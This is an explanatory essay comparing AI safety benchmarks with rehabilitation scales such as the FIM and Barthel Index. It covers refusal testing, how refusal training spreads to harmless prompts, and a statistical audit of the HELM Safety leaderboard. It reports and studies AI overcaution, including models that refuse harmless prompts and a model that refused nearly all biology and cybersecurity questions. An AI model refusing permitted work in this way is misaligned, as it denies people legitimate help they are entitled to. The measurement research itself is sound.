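The results also reveal little about safety fine-tuning. Safety policy was the stated reason for 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models, and on the should-refuse prompts every refusal was a block by a content filter, not text written by the model. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern to the whole service, including any filters, rather than to the model alone. To find out what the training achieved, a tester would need access to the model without the filter.

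### Over-refusal from 2023 to late 2026

*XSTest* (2023) was the first test devoted to over-refusal. It contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Several leading models of the time refused many of them, and *XSTest* attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the method. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and reworded each as several harmless ones that still sounded risky. Three other models then voted on which were safe to keep, leaving 80,000. Across 32 models, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The harmless prompts in this comparison were about 1,000 especially hard ones, each of which at least three large models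 had rejected, so the over-refusal rates describe difficult cases rather than ordinary use.

Despite the strong correlation in *OR-Bench*, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models with public weights. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of *OR-Bench*'s harmless prompts and gave harmful responses to 0.16% of its toxic ones, while Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. The two studies tested different models and measured safety differently. *OR-Bench* counted rejections of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful content in the replies. A reply that corrects a hateful premise isn't a rejection, but it isn't harmful either. Many models do become safer at the expense of over-refusing, but the better ones in the audit show that a model can be safe without refusing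 many harmless prompts.

In late 2026 the leading models seldom over-refuse everyday requests, but they still often refuse requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic expects its classifiers, which automatically screen requests, to keep blocking some harmless uses. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking.

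People in cybersecurity and biology complain that refusals hinder legitimate work. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security group Talos, argues that restrictive models hamper teams responding to an attack. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports significant refusal rates on routine laboratory tasks. It explains that safeguards react to the wording of a request, so they can block a harmless task that contains an alarming keyword and miss a hazard inside a protein structure file. Both organisations have a commercial interest in fewer refusals, but LatchBio's complaint is that safeguards do a poor job of telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, which should also worry people who want strict safeguards.

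Testers are starting to score both errors together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Any such score can go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards.

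### Why training on refusals causes over-refusal

In the simplest kind of safety fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, point out that most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In a request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, asking for help and making a video are both harmless. Training links the refusal to the whole request, so the harmless parts can become what they call *refusal triggers*.

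In one test, a language model removed the harmful intent from each training request and kept the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open it legally. Before training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful examples alone, it refused all of them. When ordinary harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% for loose paraphrases that dropped several details, as one would expect if refusal spreads to requests that resemble the harmful ones.

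*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the same spread during training. The more similarly a model processes two prompts, the more a training step on one changes its response to the other. In a small Qwen model, the probability of refusing an entirely normal prompt rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

This suggests that developers should choose harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general-purpose examples with only 248 built from the refusal triggers. With the general examples, the model came to refuse 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. With the matched ones it refused 1%. On a pair of harmful and harmless test sets, their figures give these values:

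| Llama 3 (uncensored) | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Trained with general examples | 100% | 96% | 0.04 |
| Trained with matched examples | 97% | 56% | 0.41 |

The first training run was a complete success as measured by refusal rate, but it left the model slightly worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones than no safety training. The matched examples helped a great deal, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless prompts. The scorer only checked for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so it would have missed refusals worded differently.

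Those stock phrases may be part of the cause. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the usual refusal into a stock opening and a reason. They fine-tuned four models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety responses. When trained on both parts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of harmful prompts but properly answered only 40% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, the same rates as model A in the earlier example. It declined, for instance, to explain how to blow up a balloon. When trained on the reason alone, it properly answered 65% of these harmless prompts, and when the reasons named the specific danger, it answered 75%. *J* rose from 0.38 to about 0.6 and then 0.7.

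A plausible explanation is that the model can learn to give a fixed formula just by noticing an alarming word, but has to use more of the request to state why it is dangerous. Two further experiments support this. In the first, Kim and Kim added the formula only to the 51 or so training responses whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. Prompts with most of the other test words were little affected, though the model answered fewer prompts about money whichever word they chose. The second experiment showed that repetition does damage even when the repeated words contain no refusal. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", the share of *XSTest*'s harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 71% to 44%.

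Dropping the formula raised the share of harmful prompts that Llama answered from 2% to 6% on one of the two sets. The two versions did about equally well on tests with jailbreaks. These were small models with little safety training, so the figures do not transfer to commercial systems, whose developers use larger and more varied data. But commercial systems can show the same pattern. Anthropic found that in coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused legitimate requests more often.

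### Measuring more than answer or refuse

*J* accounts for both errors but still sorts every response into one of two categories. In the biology test, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave a full answer to 16.2% of the dual-use prompts. Grok refused almost all the rest, while Gemini mostly gave partial answers that included caveats and left out substantive parts. Grok's refusal rate of 82% and Gemini's of 17% make Gemini look far more permissive. Whether Gemini was more permissive depends on what its partial answers contained. Weidener and colleagues describe partial answers as ranging from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards harmless information, and have not yet graded them.

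Rehabilitation scales often make finer distinctions. The Barthel Index, a measure of everyday tasks, gives different scores for getting from bed to chair alone, with a little help, with a lot of help or not at all. Scoring a model's responses on a graded scale similarly requires deciding what the best response would be.

OpenAI's safe-completion training makes that decision by asking for as much help as its policy allows. The older training led to odd results, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework composition from a distance, then refused a request for the same information in more suspicious wording. Under the new method, each response in the reinforcement learning stage earns a reward

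*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. A curt refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a safe general overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and a dangerous recipe 1 × 0 = 0. The multiplication stops helpfulness from making up for a severe violation. It does allow some trading in borderline cases, since a very helpful response with *s* = 0.5 earns more than a fully compliant one with *h* = 0.4.

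Yuan and colleagues evaluated models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A grading model marked each response safe or unsafe and scored the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (a flat refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 4 (a full answer). To isolate the effect of the training, they compared two models that differed only in the safety method. Safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts, kept it about the same on benign and malicious ones, and raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than a point. They also graded how severe the failures were on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Of GPT-5's unsafe responses, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

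The developer ran these tests on its own method, mostly against its own policy. But people outside the company who had not seen the policy reached similar conclusions. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's more helpful in 30%. *Let Them Down Easy!*, by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, found in a study of 480 participants that general information without actionable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. That result shows what users prefer, which is relevant to helpfulness but is not evidence of safety. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious and keeps the refusal, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

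Sometimes a model should respond by asking a question. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. A model did well if it asked for clarification, declined or deferred to someone else, and badly if it gave a substantive answer. An automatic classifier sorted the responses into nine categories, which separated refusals that ended the conversation from those that invited the user to clarify. The four models answered when they shouldn't have between 58.0% and 98.8% of the time. The prompts didn't need to be dangerous to cause this problem, so an ordinary safety test would have missed it.

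Conversations with users in distress need finer grading still. If someone writes that they have been thinking about suicide, the reply "I can't discuss that" contains nothing harmful and would pass many safety tests. A competent response would take the person seriously, ask whether they are in immediate danger, tell them where to get help and avoid giving information about methods. A tester would have to score these elements separately, much as Yu and colleagues did when they rated models' conversations with teenagers on a scale for therapists. Low over-refusal does not guarantee such competence. Anthropic found very low over-refusal in Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but in the same report it found that some of their responses about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. Anthropic says it largely dealt with these problems by changing the models' standing instructions in its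 own app.

Proposals to evaluate moral competence would test both whether a model responds appropriately and whether it bases its response on the considerations that matter. Fukui's autonomy metrics would assess the second from the model's own reasoning, but the Google training run described earlier shows that training can change what a model writes in its reasoning without improving what it does. A tester could instead change details of the case and check whether the response changes. If a user asks how to get into a locked flat, the response should depend on whether the flat is the user's own or a former partner's, but not on whether the user is called Anna or Ahmed. The score could be the share of relevant changes that alter the response appropriately, minus the share of irrelevant changes that alter it at all. This score has the same form as *J*, and a model that simply reacts to the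 word "locked" would score low. A high score would not show that the model understands morality, and people would still disagree about which details are relevant.

### Reliability of graded scores

Scorers can generally agree on what counts as a refusal much more easily than on how helpful or harmful a response is. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judge models agreed almost perfectly on rates of over-refusal but much less on rates of harmful compliance. A developer who adopts a scale with more grades may therefore get results that depend more on the judge.

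Some distinctions are harder to make than others, though. In the biology test, the three main judges chose three different labels for only 257 of 12,684 responses. In these cases, Weidener and colleagues recorded the most restrictive label, which was some form of refusal or non-response in 256 of them. Even if all 256 were wrong, the overall refusal rate would change by only about two percentage points. Kim and Kim had a judge model make a subtler distinction, between real answers and evasive or overcautious ones, and it agreed closely with human raters (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

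More categories can also help reveal a faulty test. Using nine categories, Gupta found that Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to fall into a run of refusals on ambiguous prompts. The pattern came from presenting the prompts one after another in the same session, and it disappeared when Gupta repeated the test with a fresh session for each prompt. A simple count of unanswered prompts would have combined these refusals with requests for clarification, and might have hidden the fault.

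Developers can limit the risk by recording the detailed grades and reporting agreement separately for each boundary between them. If judges cannot reliably separate two neighbouring grades, developers can merge them. They can still calculate an ordinary refusal rate from the same data, but a refusal rate alone does not contain enough detail to recover the grades.

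## Whether a total score measures one thing

After grading a set of responses or everyday tasks, people usually add up the grades or average them. This rests on two assumptions. The first is that a point is worth the same anywhere on the scale. The second is that all the items measure the same attribute, so that a point gained on one can make up for a point lost on another. Rehabilitation researchers have argued about both assumptions since the 1980s, and AI researchers have recently begun to test the second with the same statistical methods.

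### The Barthel Index and the FIM

The Barthel Index, which Mahoney and Barthel published in 1965, covers ten everyday activities: feeding, bathing, grooming, dressing, bowel control, bladder control, using the toilet, getting between bed and chair, walking and climbing stairs. Strokengine's *Barthel Index (BI)* explains that the items are weighted by how much nursing care they require. A patient gets 5 points for independence in bathing, 10 in feeding and 15 in walking, and the total runs from 0 to 100. Under the guidelines in SCIRE Project's *Barthel Index* (2022), a patient who needs supervision does not count as independent.

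The Functional Independence Measure (FIM) followed in 1987 and was meant to overcome limitations of the Barthel Index. Thirteen of its 18 items are motor and cover self-care, bladder and bowel control, transfers (to a bed or chair, a toilet, and a bath or shower), walking or using a wheelchair, and climbing stairs. The other five are cognitive: comprehension, expression, social interaction, problem solving and memory. Staff rate each item from 1 (the patient does less than a quarter of the task) to 7 (complete independence), so the total runs from 18 to 126. A rating of 5 means the patient needs only supervision.

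Ruth and Daniel are two invented patients. Ruth has a spinal cord injury. She thinks and speaks as well as ever and feeds herself, but she needs a lot of help to wash, use the toilet and get in and out of her wheelchair. Daniel has a brain injury. He can walk and dress with someone watching, but he remembers little, struggles to follow a conversation and cannot solve simple problems.

| FIM section | Possible range | Ruth | Daniel |
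|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care (6 items) | 6–42 | 28 | 30 |
| Bladder and bowel (2) | 2–14 | 4 | 12 |
| Transfers (3) | 3–21 | 6 | 15 |
| Walking or wheelchair, stairs (2) | 2–14 | 7 | 10 |
| Communication (2) | 2–14 | 14 | 6 |
| Social interaction, problem solving, memory (3) | 3–21 | 21 | 7 |
| **Total** | **18–126** | **80** | **80** |

According to AAPM&R, general guidelines equated a FIM total of 80 with two hours of help a day, 60 with four hours, and over 100 with none. Two hours might be about right for both patients, but a carer could give Ruth hers in a morning and an evening visit, whereas Daniel might leave a pan on the stove at any time of day. Someone planning their care would need the rows of the table as well as the total. The Barthel Index would be even less useful for Daniel, because it has no items on memory or communication, and his main difficulties would affect his score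 only through the supervision he needs.

### Adding ordinal scores

FIM ratings form an *ordinal scale*, so the numbers give an order but not equal steps. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but nobody has established that the two improvements are the same size. In 1989 Merbitz, Morris and Grip criticised the common practice of doing arithmetic with such numbers. *The use of raw scores from ordinal scales* (Grimby, Tennant and Tesio, 2012) summarises their argument that sums and averages of ordinal scores are not logically valid, and may lead to misleading conclusions, because the sizes of the intervals are unknown. If one patient gains 10 points and another gains 5, the first has not necessarily improved twice as much, or even more.

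Wright and Linacre (1989), in *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval*, accepted the warning but thought the problem had a solution. All data, they argued, begin as counts of events or steps, and researchers have to construct a measure from them. The answer "plenty" is one step up from the bottom of a scale labelled "none", "plenty", "nearly all" and "all", and "almost none" is one step up from the bottom of a scale labelled "none", "almost none", "just a little" and "all". Both answers are counted as 1, although they describe very different amounts. They made the same point about timed tests. Seconds are equal units of time, but a patient who cuts a walk across a room from 15 seconds to 5 may have improved far more than one who cuts it from 60 to 50.

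Their solution was a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised in 1953. It is the simplest form of *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate each person's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures. If a person has ability *θ* and an item has difficulty *b*, then

probability of success = e^(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*θ* − *b*))

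Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in units called *logits*. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success on any item by about 2.7.

*The Structure and Stability of the Functional Independence Measure* (Linacre, Heinemann and colleagues, 1994) estimated that, for patients entering rehabilitation, eating had a difficulty of −1.19 logits and climbing stairs a difficulty of 1.73. If each item were simply passed or failed, a patient with an ability of 0 would have a 77% chance of eating independently and a 15% chance of managing the stairs. If the patient's ability rose by one logit, the chances would rise to 90% and 33%. For real FIM ratings, researchers apply the same formula to each step between neighbouring ratings and estimate a separate difficulty for each step.

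The model requires that an item be equally hard for everyone of the same ability, and that a person's estimated ability not depend on which items the examiner uses. If the ratings fit the model, the total contains all the information in them about the person's ability, and a table can convert it to an interval scale, on which equal distances represent equal differences in ability. People with the same total would also have roughly the same profile. Ruth and Daniel plainly violate that condition. Analysts look for patients and items that don't fit the model with *fit statistics*, which compare the actual ratings with those the model predicts.

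### Floors and ceilings

Converting total scores to logits makes the most difference near the ends of the scale. *The Functional Independence Measure 18-Item Version* (Maritz, Tennant and colleagues, 2019) includes a conversion table based on Swiss patients. In that table, a rise from 18 to 28 points corresponds to 2.46 logits and a rise from 70 to 80 to 0.63, so ten points represent almost four times as much improvement at the bottom of the scale as in the middle. Linacre and colleagues had found the same ratio in American data. Points near the top also represent more improvement than points in the middle, because a patient who already scores 7 on most items can gain points only on the few hardest.

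A therapist who watches raw totals may therefore think that a patient nearing the top has stopped improving. Grimby and colleagues warn that calling a patient "plateaued" is probably wrong unless other clinical evidence supports it. Linacre and colleagues called the FIM's ceiling illusory for this reason, but they had left out patients who were completely independent at discharge, so their analysis covers only people whose scores were still rising slowly near the top.

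A conversion table cannot separate people who all have the maximum score, so the test needs harder items. Researchers usually report a *ceiling effect* when more than 15% of patients have the highest possible score, a criterion that *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* (2026) applied to the FIM. Amatya, Elmalik and colleagues (2022) assessed 91 patients at a rehabilitation unit in Melbourne. At discharge, at least three-quarters of them had the full 14 points for communication. If some of these people went on improving at home, the communication score could not have shown it. A systematic review of arm and hand measures, *Psychometric properties of measures of upper limb activity performance in adults* (2021), cites evidence that the Barthel Index also has a ceiling effect in people more than six months after a stroke.

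### One FIM score or two

Linacre and colleagues used the FIM ratings of 14,799 patients at admission and discharge to test whether the 18 items measure one attribute. When they analysed all the items together, ratings on the cognitive items varied more than their statistical model predicted. The cognitive items also became harder relative to the motor items between admission and discharge, because patients improved more on motor tasks. The same total therefore meant something different at discharge than at admission. When they analysed the motor and cognitive items separately, the item difficulties were nearly stable, and they recommended reporting two scores.

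A few motor items still fitted poorly, which can happen when the same score has two meanings. For example, the FIM guide told staff to enter a 1 for stairs if they did not ask a patient to climb them because it looked unsafe. A 1 could therefore mean that the patient had needed total assistance or that nobody had let the patient try.

Dickson and Köhler thought two scores were too few. In *The multi-dimensionality of the FIM motor items precludes an interval scaling* (1996), they argued that on a true one-dimensional scale, anyone who could climb stairs could also eat normally, yet some people can climb stairs but not eat normally. This argument is too strict, because the Rasch model predicts likely outcomes and allows exceptions. They also ran a principal components analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together. In 515 patients, they found more than one significant factor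 among the motor items. This evidence is stronger, although such an analysis can also produce extra factors because some items are much easier than others.

More recently, Maritz and colleagues defended the single total. They drew a sample of 946 cases from the records of 11,103 Swiss patients and confirmed that the 18 items do not fit the Rasch model as they stand. Grouping similar items, such as all the self-care items, did not help. They then put alternate items into two sets of nine, each with some self-care, mobility and cognition items, and these two sets fitted the model well. They concluded that the total measures a broad attribute, functional independence, and that earlier findings of several dimensions may have come from items that overlap too much, such as the three kinds of transfer.

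Their result supports using the total as a summary, but it is weaker evidence that the items measure one thing. Two sets of items with the same mix will tend to agree even if the items measure two different things. Wright and Linacre mention an examination that combines medical and legal questions. If an examiner split it into halves with the same proportions of medicine and law, candidates' scores on the two halves would probably agree well. You still couldn't tell from a candidate's total whether to consult her about medicine or law. Similarly, the Swiss table converts Ruth's 80 and Daniel's 80 to the same interval score, 79.7.

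### The case for raw totals

Many clinicians have reasons to keep adding raw scores. If staff have rated every patient on every item, raw totals and converted scores put patients in the same order, and the relation between them is nearly linear in the middle of the range. Wright and Linacre, who oppose adding raw scores, say this is why it so often seems to work. Staff who only want to know which patients need the most help would gain little from conversion.

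Some statisticians also reject the rule that the type of scale decides which calculations are allowed (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993, *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*). On this view, a calculation should be judged by whether it answers a useful question. For example, the guideline described earlier linked FIM totals to hours of help. If the total predicts a carer's hours well enough to plan a rota, it is useful for that purpose whether or not its points are equal units.

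This defence covers only uses that somebody has checked. A total that predicts hours of care may still be a poor measure of how much a patient improved, particularly when one patient started near the bottom of the scale and another in the middle. Hospitals have compared their results partly on the basis of such totals, and in the US they have been paid partly on that basis too. As a compromise, Grimby and colleagues suggest that clinicians keep recording raw scores and that researchers convert them using a published table before calculating with them.

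### An audit of an AI safety leaderboard

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, scores language models on five safety benchmarks and averages the results into one number. Four of the five include prompts that a model ought to refuse. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether one attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, underlies the scores on those four. They analysed 81 of the 87 models on the leaderboard, leaving out those with incomplete data.

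Three of the four datasets were *saturated*, the usual term in AI for a ceiling effect. Average pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful prompts from XSTest were between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. These datasets could still distinguish between weaker models, just as the FIM's communication items could distinguish between patients who had recently had a severe stroke. The newest models in the pool date from November 2025, so the audit does not show how the leading models of late 2026 would score.

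Only the fourth dataset, HarmBench, left enough room for differences, with an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues used its three kinds of prompts: 199 *standard* prompts, which ask directly for something harmful; 99 *contextual* prompts, which place the request in a longer scenario; and 100 *copyright* prompts, which ask for protected text such as song lyrics.

Different pass rates on the three kinds would not have shown that they measure different attributes, because one kind might simply be harder. The researchers therefore used a form of item response theory that allows several abilities:

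probability of passing item *j* = σ(*a*ⱼ₁(*θ*₁ − *b*ⱼ₁) + *a*ⱼ₂(*θ*₂ − *b*ⱼ₂) + …)

Here σ(*x*) means e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*). Each *θ* is one of the language model's abilities, each *b* is a difficulty, and each *a* is the item's *discrimination*, how strongly the chance of passing depends on that ability. With one ability and every *a* equal to 1, this is the Rasch model. Suppose a language model has an ability of 2 on standard prompts and −1 on copyright prompts, and takes one item of each kind, both with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. Its chance of passing is 88% on the first item and 27% on the second. A single ability halfway between, 0.5, would predict 62% for both, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

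Stewart and colleagues compared the statistical models by how well they predicted responses left out of the fitting. They fitted each one to 80% of the passes and failures, used it to predict the remaining 20%, and did this for five random splits. They measured error by *log-loss*, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the statistical model gave to each actual outcome. An outcome given a 90% probability has a loss of 0.11, while one given a 10% probability has a loss of 2.30. The last column below converts each log-loss into the geometric average of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes.

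| Statistical model | Log-loss | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a 67% chance of passing every time | 0.63 | 53% |
| One ability, items differ in difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, Rasch model | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing each item added | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each subject area | 0.255 | 77% |

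The 0.470 is suspect because the model that produced it fitted the training data much worse than the Rasch model did. The Rasch model is a special case of that more flexible model, which should therefore have fitted at least as well. Its poor fit suggests that the estimation went wrong. The fair comparison, which Stewart and colleagues emphasise, is between the best one-ability model at 0.322 and the three-ability model at 0.258. The three-ability model did better on all five splits. Statistical models with two to ten dimensions learned from the data reached about 0.28.

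Much of the separation comes from the copyright prompts. Estimated abilities on standard and contextual prompts correlated at 0.79, but ability on copyright prompts correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues offer the reasonable explanation that whether a language model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training. A model that has never seen the words cannot recite them, so a low count of bad outputs may again reflect an inability rather than recognition of a reason to refuse.

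When the researchers removed the copyright prompts and repeated the comparison, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293). They treat this as evidence of some remaining structure, not as proof of two distinct attributes. This caution is justified because contextual prompts resemble one another in length and layout, and items that overlap in these ways can look like a separate dimension, as Maritz and colleagues argued about the FIM. The audit is therefore strong evidence against averaging copyright scores with the rest, but much weaker evidence against combining scores from standard and contextual prompts.

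### Differences between developers

If HarmBench measured one attribute, two language models with the same amount of it should have the same chance of passing any given prompt, whichever company built them. Psychologists check this with tests for *differential item functioning*, which look for items that two groups pass at different rates even when matched on ability. Matching is essential here because the closed models in the pool passed 78% of prompts on average and the open ones 51%. Once Stewart and colleagues had matched the two groups, no individual prompt stood out.

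The comparison by company used 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. The models were sorted into three bands of ability, and the two companies' odds of passing each prompt were compared within each band. The threshold for flagging a difference came from 5,000 simulated tables of responses in which the companies did not differ. It was set so that the largest difference in a table exceeded it in only 5% of the simulations.

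Thirteen of the 398 prompts crossed this threshold when the researchers matched models on a single ability score, but only one did when they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability. The same could happen with Ruth and Daniel, who both total 80. A researcher who matched them on that total would see Ruth score much lower on stairs and might suspect that the item is unfair to people with spinal injuries. Matching patients on motor ability instead would remove much of the apparent unfairness.

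The drop from 13 to one does not show that the companies' models behave alike. Stewart and colleagues point out that the separate ability scores come from the same prompts being tested, so a real difference between the companies on contextual prompts, for example, would go into the ability scores and not show up in the comparison. Models from one company also share training methods, so they are not independent examples. The drop was proportionally smaller under a looser standard, which set a separate threshold for each prompt. By that standard, the researchers flagged 94 prompts with the single score and 50 with the three separate scores, and chance alone would produce about 20. Some differences also remained when they matched by subject area, mainly on prompts about cybercrime.

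All these results depend on how HELM scores HarmBench. Two language models judged each response on a five-point rubric, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave full marks. HarmBench's own scoring method, or a more lenient threshold, might produce a different pattern.

### Grades of severity

That threshold also treats a response that fell just short of full marks the same as complete instructions for making a poison. Stewart and colleagues used it because statistical models for graded scores have to estimate several quantities for each item, and 81 language models provide little data for that. But most safety benchmarks do not record severity at all. In the collection Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 do, and only 14 of those justify their grades with earlier research, industry standards or policies on AI use. The others rely on their designers' judgement or on labels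 from a language model, or give no reason.

Severity grades are ordinal, so the objection of Merbitz and his colleagues applies to them too. Yu and colleagues recommend treating risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, which is standard in safety engineering. Suppose that in 1,000 responses one model produces ten failures of grade 1 and another produces two of grade 5. Multiplying the grade by the number of failures gives 10 for each, so the models look equally risky. If the designer had numbered the same five grades 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the results would be 10 and 32. Both numberings put the grades in the same order, so the responses give no basis for choosing between them. The multiplication makes sense only if the numbers stand for real amounts, such as expected injuries or financial losses.

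Where nobody can estimate such amounts, a tester can report the share of responses at or above each grade, which uses only the order of the grades. OpenAI did this when it compared GPT-5 and o3 on biological prompts, reporting the share of unsafe responses that posed moderate or high harm. The reader still has to trust the line between low and moderate harm, so it matters that the designer explains where it lies.

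### What a profile can support

A *profile* reports the parts of a test separately. One example from rehabilitation is the radar diagram, a chart with one spoke for each of the FIM's 18 items. *Pre- and Postintervention Factor Structure of Functional Independence Measure* describes this diagram as the FIM's best-known output. Ruth's and Daniel's charts would be easy to tell apart.

For a language model, a profile can reveal changes that cancel out in the total. Suppose a model passes 90% of HarmBench's standard prompts, 80% of the contextual ones, which place a harmful request inside a longer scenario, and 50% of the copyright ones. After further training, it passes 90%, 60% and 70%. Its overall pass rate is about 77.5% both times, but it now fails twice as many contextual prompts and reproduces less copyrighted text. A developer who saw only the total would conclude that the training had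 changed nothing. The profile would show the developer which behaviour to work on, and a company choosing a chatbot for teenagers could check the part that matters to its users.

Profiles also have drawbacks. Each score is less certain because it depends on fewer prompts. For a pass rate of about 80%, the standard error is roughly 2 percentage points with all 398 prompts, 4 with 100, and almost 9 with the 22 prompts in HarmBench's smallest subject area. Reporting more scores also makes it more likely that some will differ by chance, and a company can advertise only the flattering ones. Linacre and colleagues argued that although every FIM item carries some information of its own, 18 separate scales would be impractical, so analysts should divide a total only where its parts differ systematically. By that standard, the audit supports reporting copyright separately from the other prompts but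 does not settle whether finer divisions are justified.

A developer who reports a profile still has to combine the scores to decide whether to release a model. Wright and Linacre's examination board is in the same position when it passes or fails a candidate on medicine and law together. The board treats the two subjects as interchangeable for that decision, and may have good reason to, but knowledge of one is still not knowledge of the other. A developer can likewise publish a total with its weights and defend the weights as a policy, or require a minimum score on each part.

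A developer who claims that one model is better than another at refusing dangerous requests needs test prompts that measure that tendency rather than something else, such as general capability or memory for song lyrics. The prompts also have to be hard enough to separate the models. If nearly every model passes a dataset, a lead of one or two points on it is weak evidence that the leading model is safer.

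## Whether raters and tests agree with one another

Even a test with well-chosen items can give different scores depending on who does the scoring. *Inter-rater reliability* is the extent to which different raters give the same subject the same score. The raters are usually therapists, nurses and doctors in rehabilitation, and mostly judge models in AI safety. Two published scores for the same AI model often come from different prompts as well as different judges.

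### Agreement between clinical raters

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree. This can be misleading when most cases are alike, because the raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. A weighted version gives partial credit when the raters' scores are close. For total scores, researchers usually report the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between patients rather than from raters or other error.

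Wiesner, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater reliability of the Fugl-Meyer Motor assessment in stroke patients*, tested a common measure of movement after a stroke. The examiner asks the patient to make a series of movements and scores each 0 (cannot do it), 1 (does it partly) or 2 (does it fully). A physiotherapist and a physician separately scored films of 50 patients. Both had attended a four-hour training course at least twice and used the test on at least 50 patients.

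The ICC was 0.98 for the total score and 0.85 for the leg section. The two raters agreed less well on single items, with a median agreement of 77% (range 44% to 100%) and a median weighted kappa of 0.69. Agreement is better on totals partly because a point too many on one item can offset a point too few on another. Kappa is useful for items such as the biceps reflex, where the raters agreed on 98% of patients but kappa was 0. They differed on one patient and gave all the other 49 the same score, so the item provided no evidence that they could tell a normal reflex from an abnormal one.

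A clinician working alone should expect somewhat lower agreement, because Wiesner and colleagues used a form of the ICC that describes the average of several raters' scores. For a single rater, the same data give an ICC of about 0.96 for the total and 0.74 for the leg. Both raters also watched the same films, so the study did not measure differences in how examiners give instructions or how patients move from one day to the next.

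Clinicians also need to work from the same instructions. Fourteen experts from six countries wrote the *Standardized International Manual of the Fugl-Meyer Assessment of Motor Function After Stroke* because differences between existing manuals made the test less reliable and results from different trials hard to combine. They voted on each section and recommended that new assessors have structured training, including supervised practice with patients.

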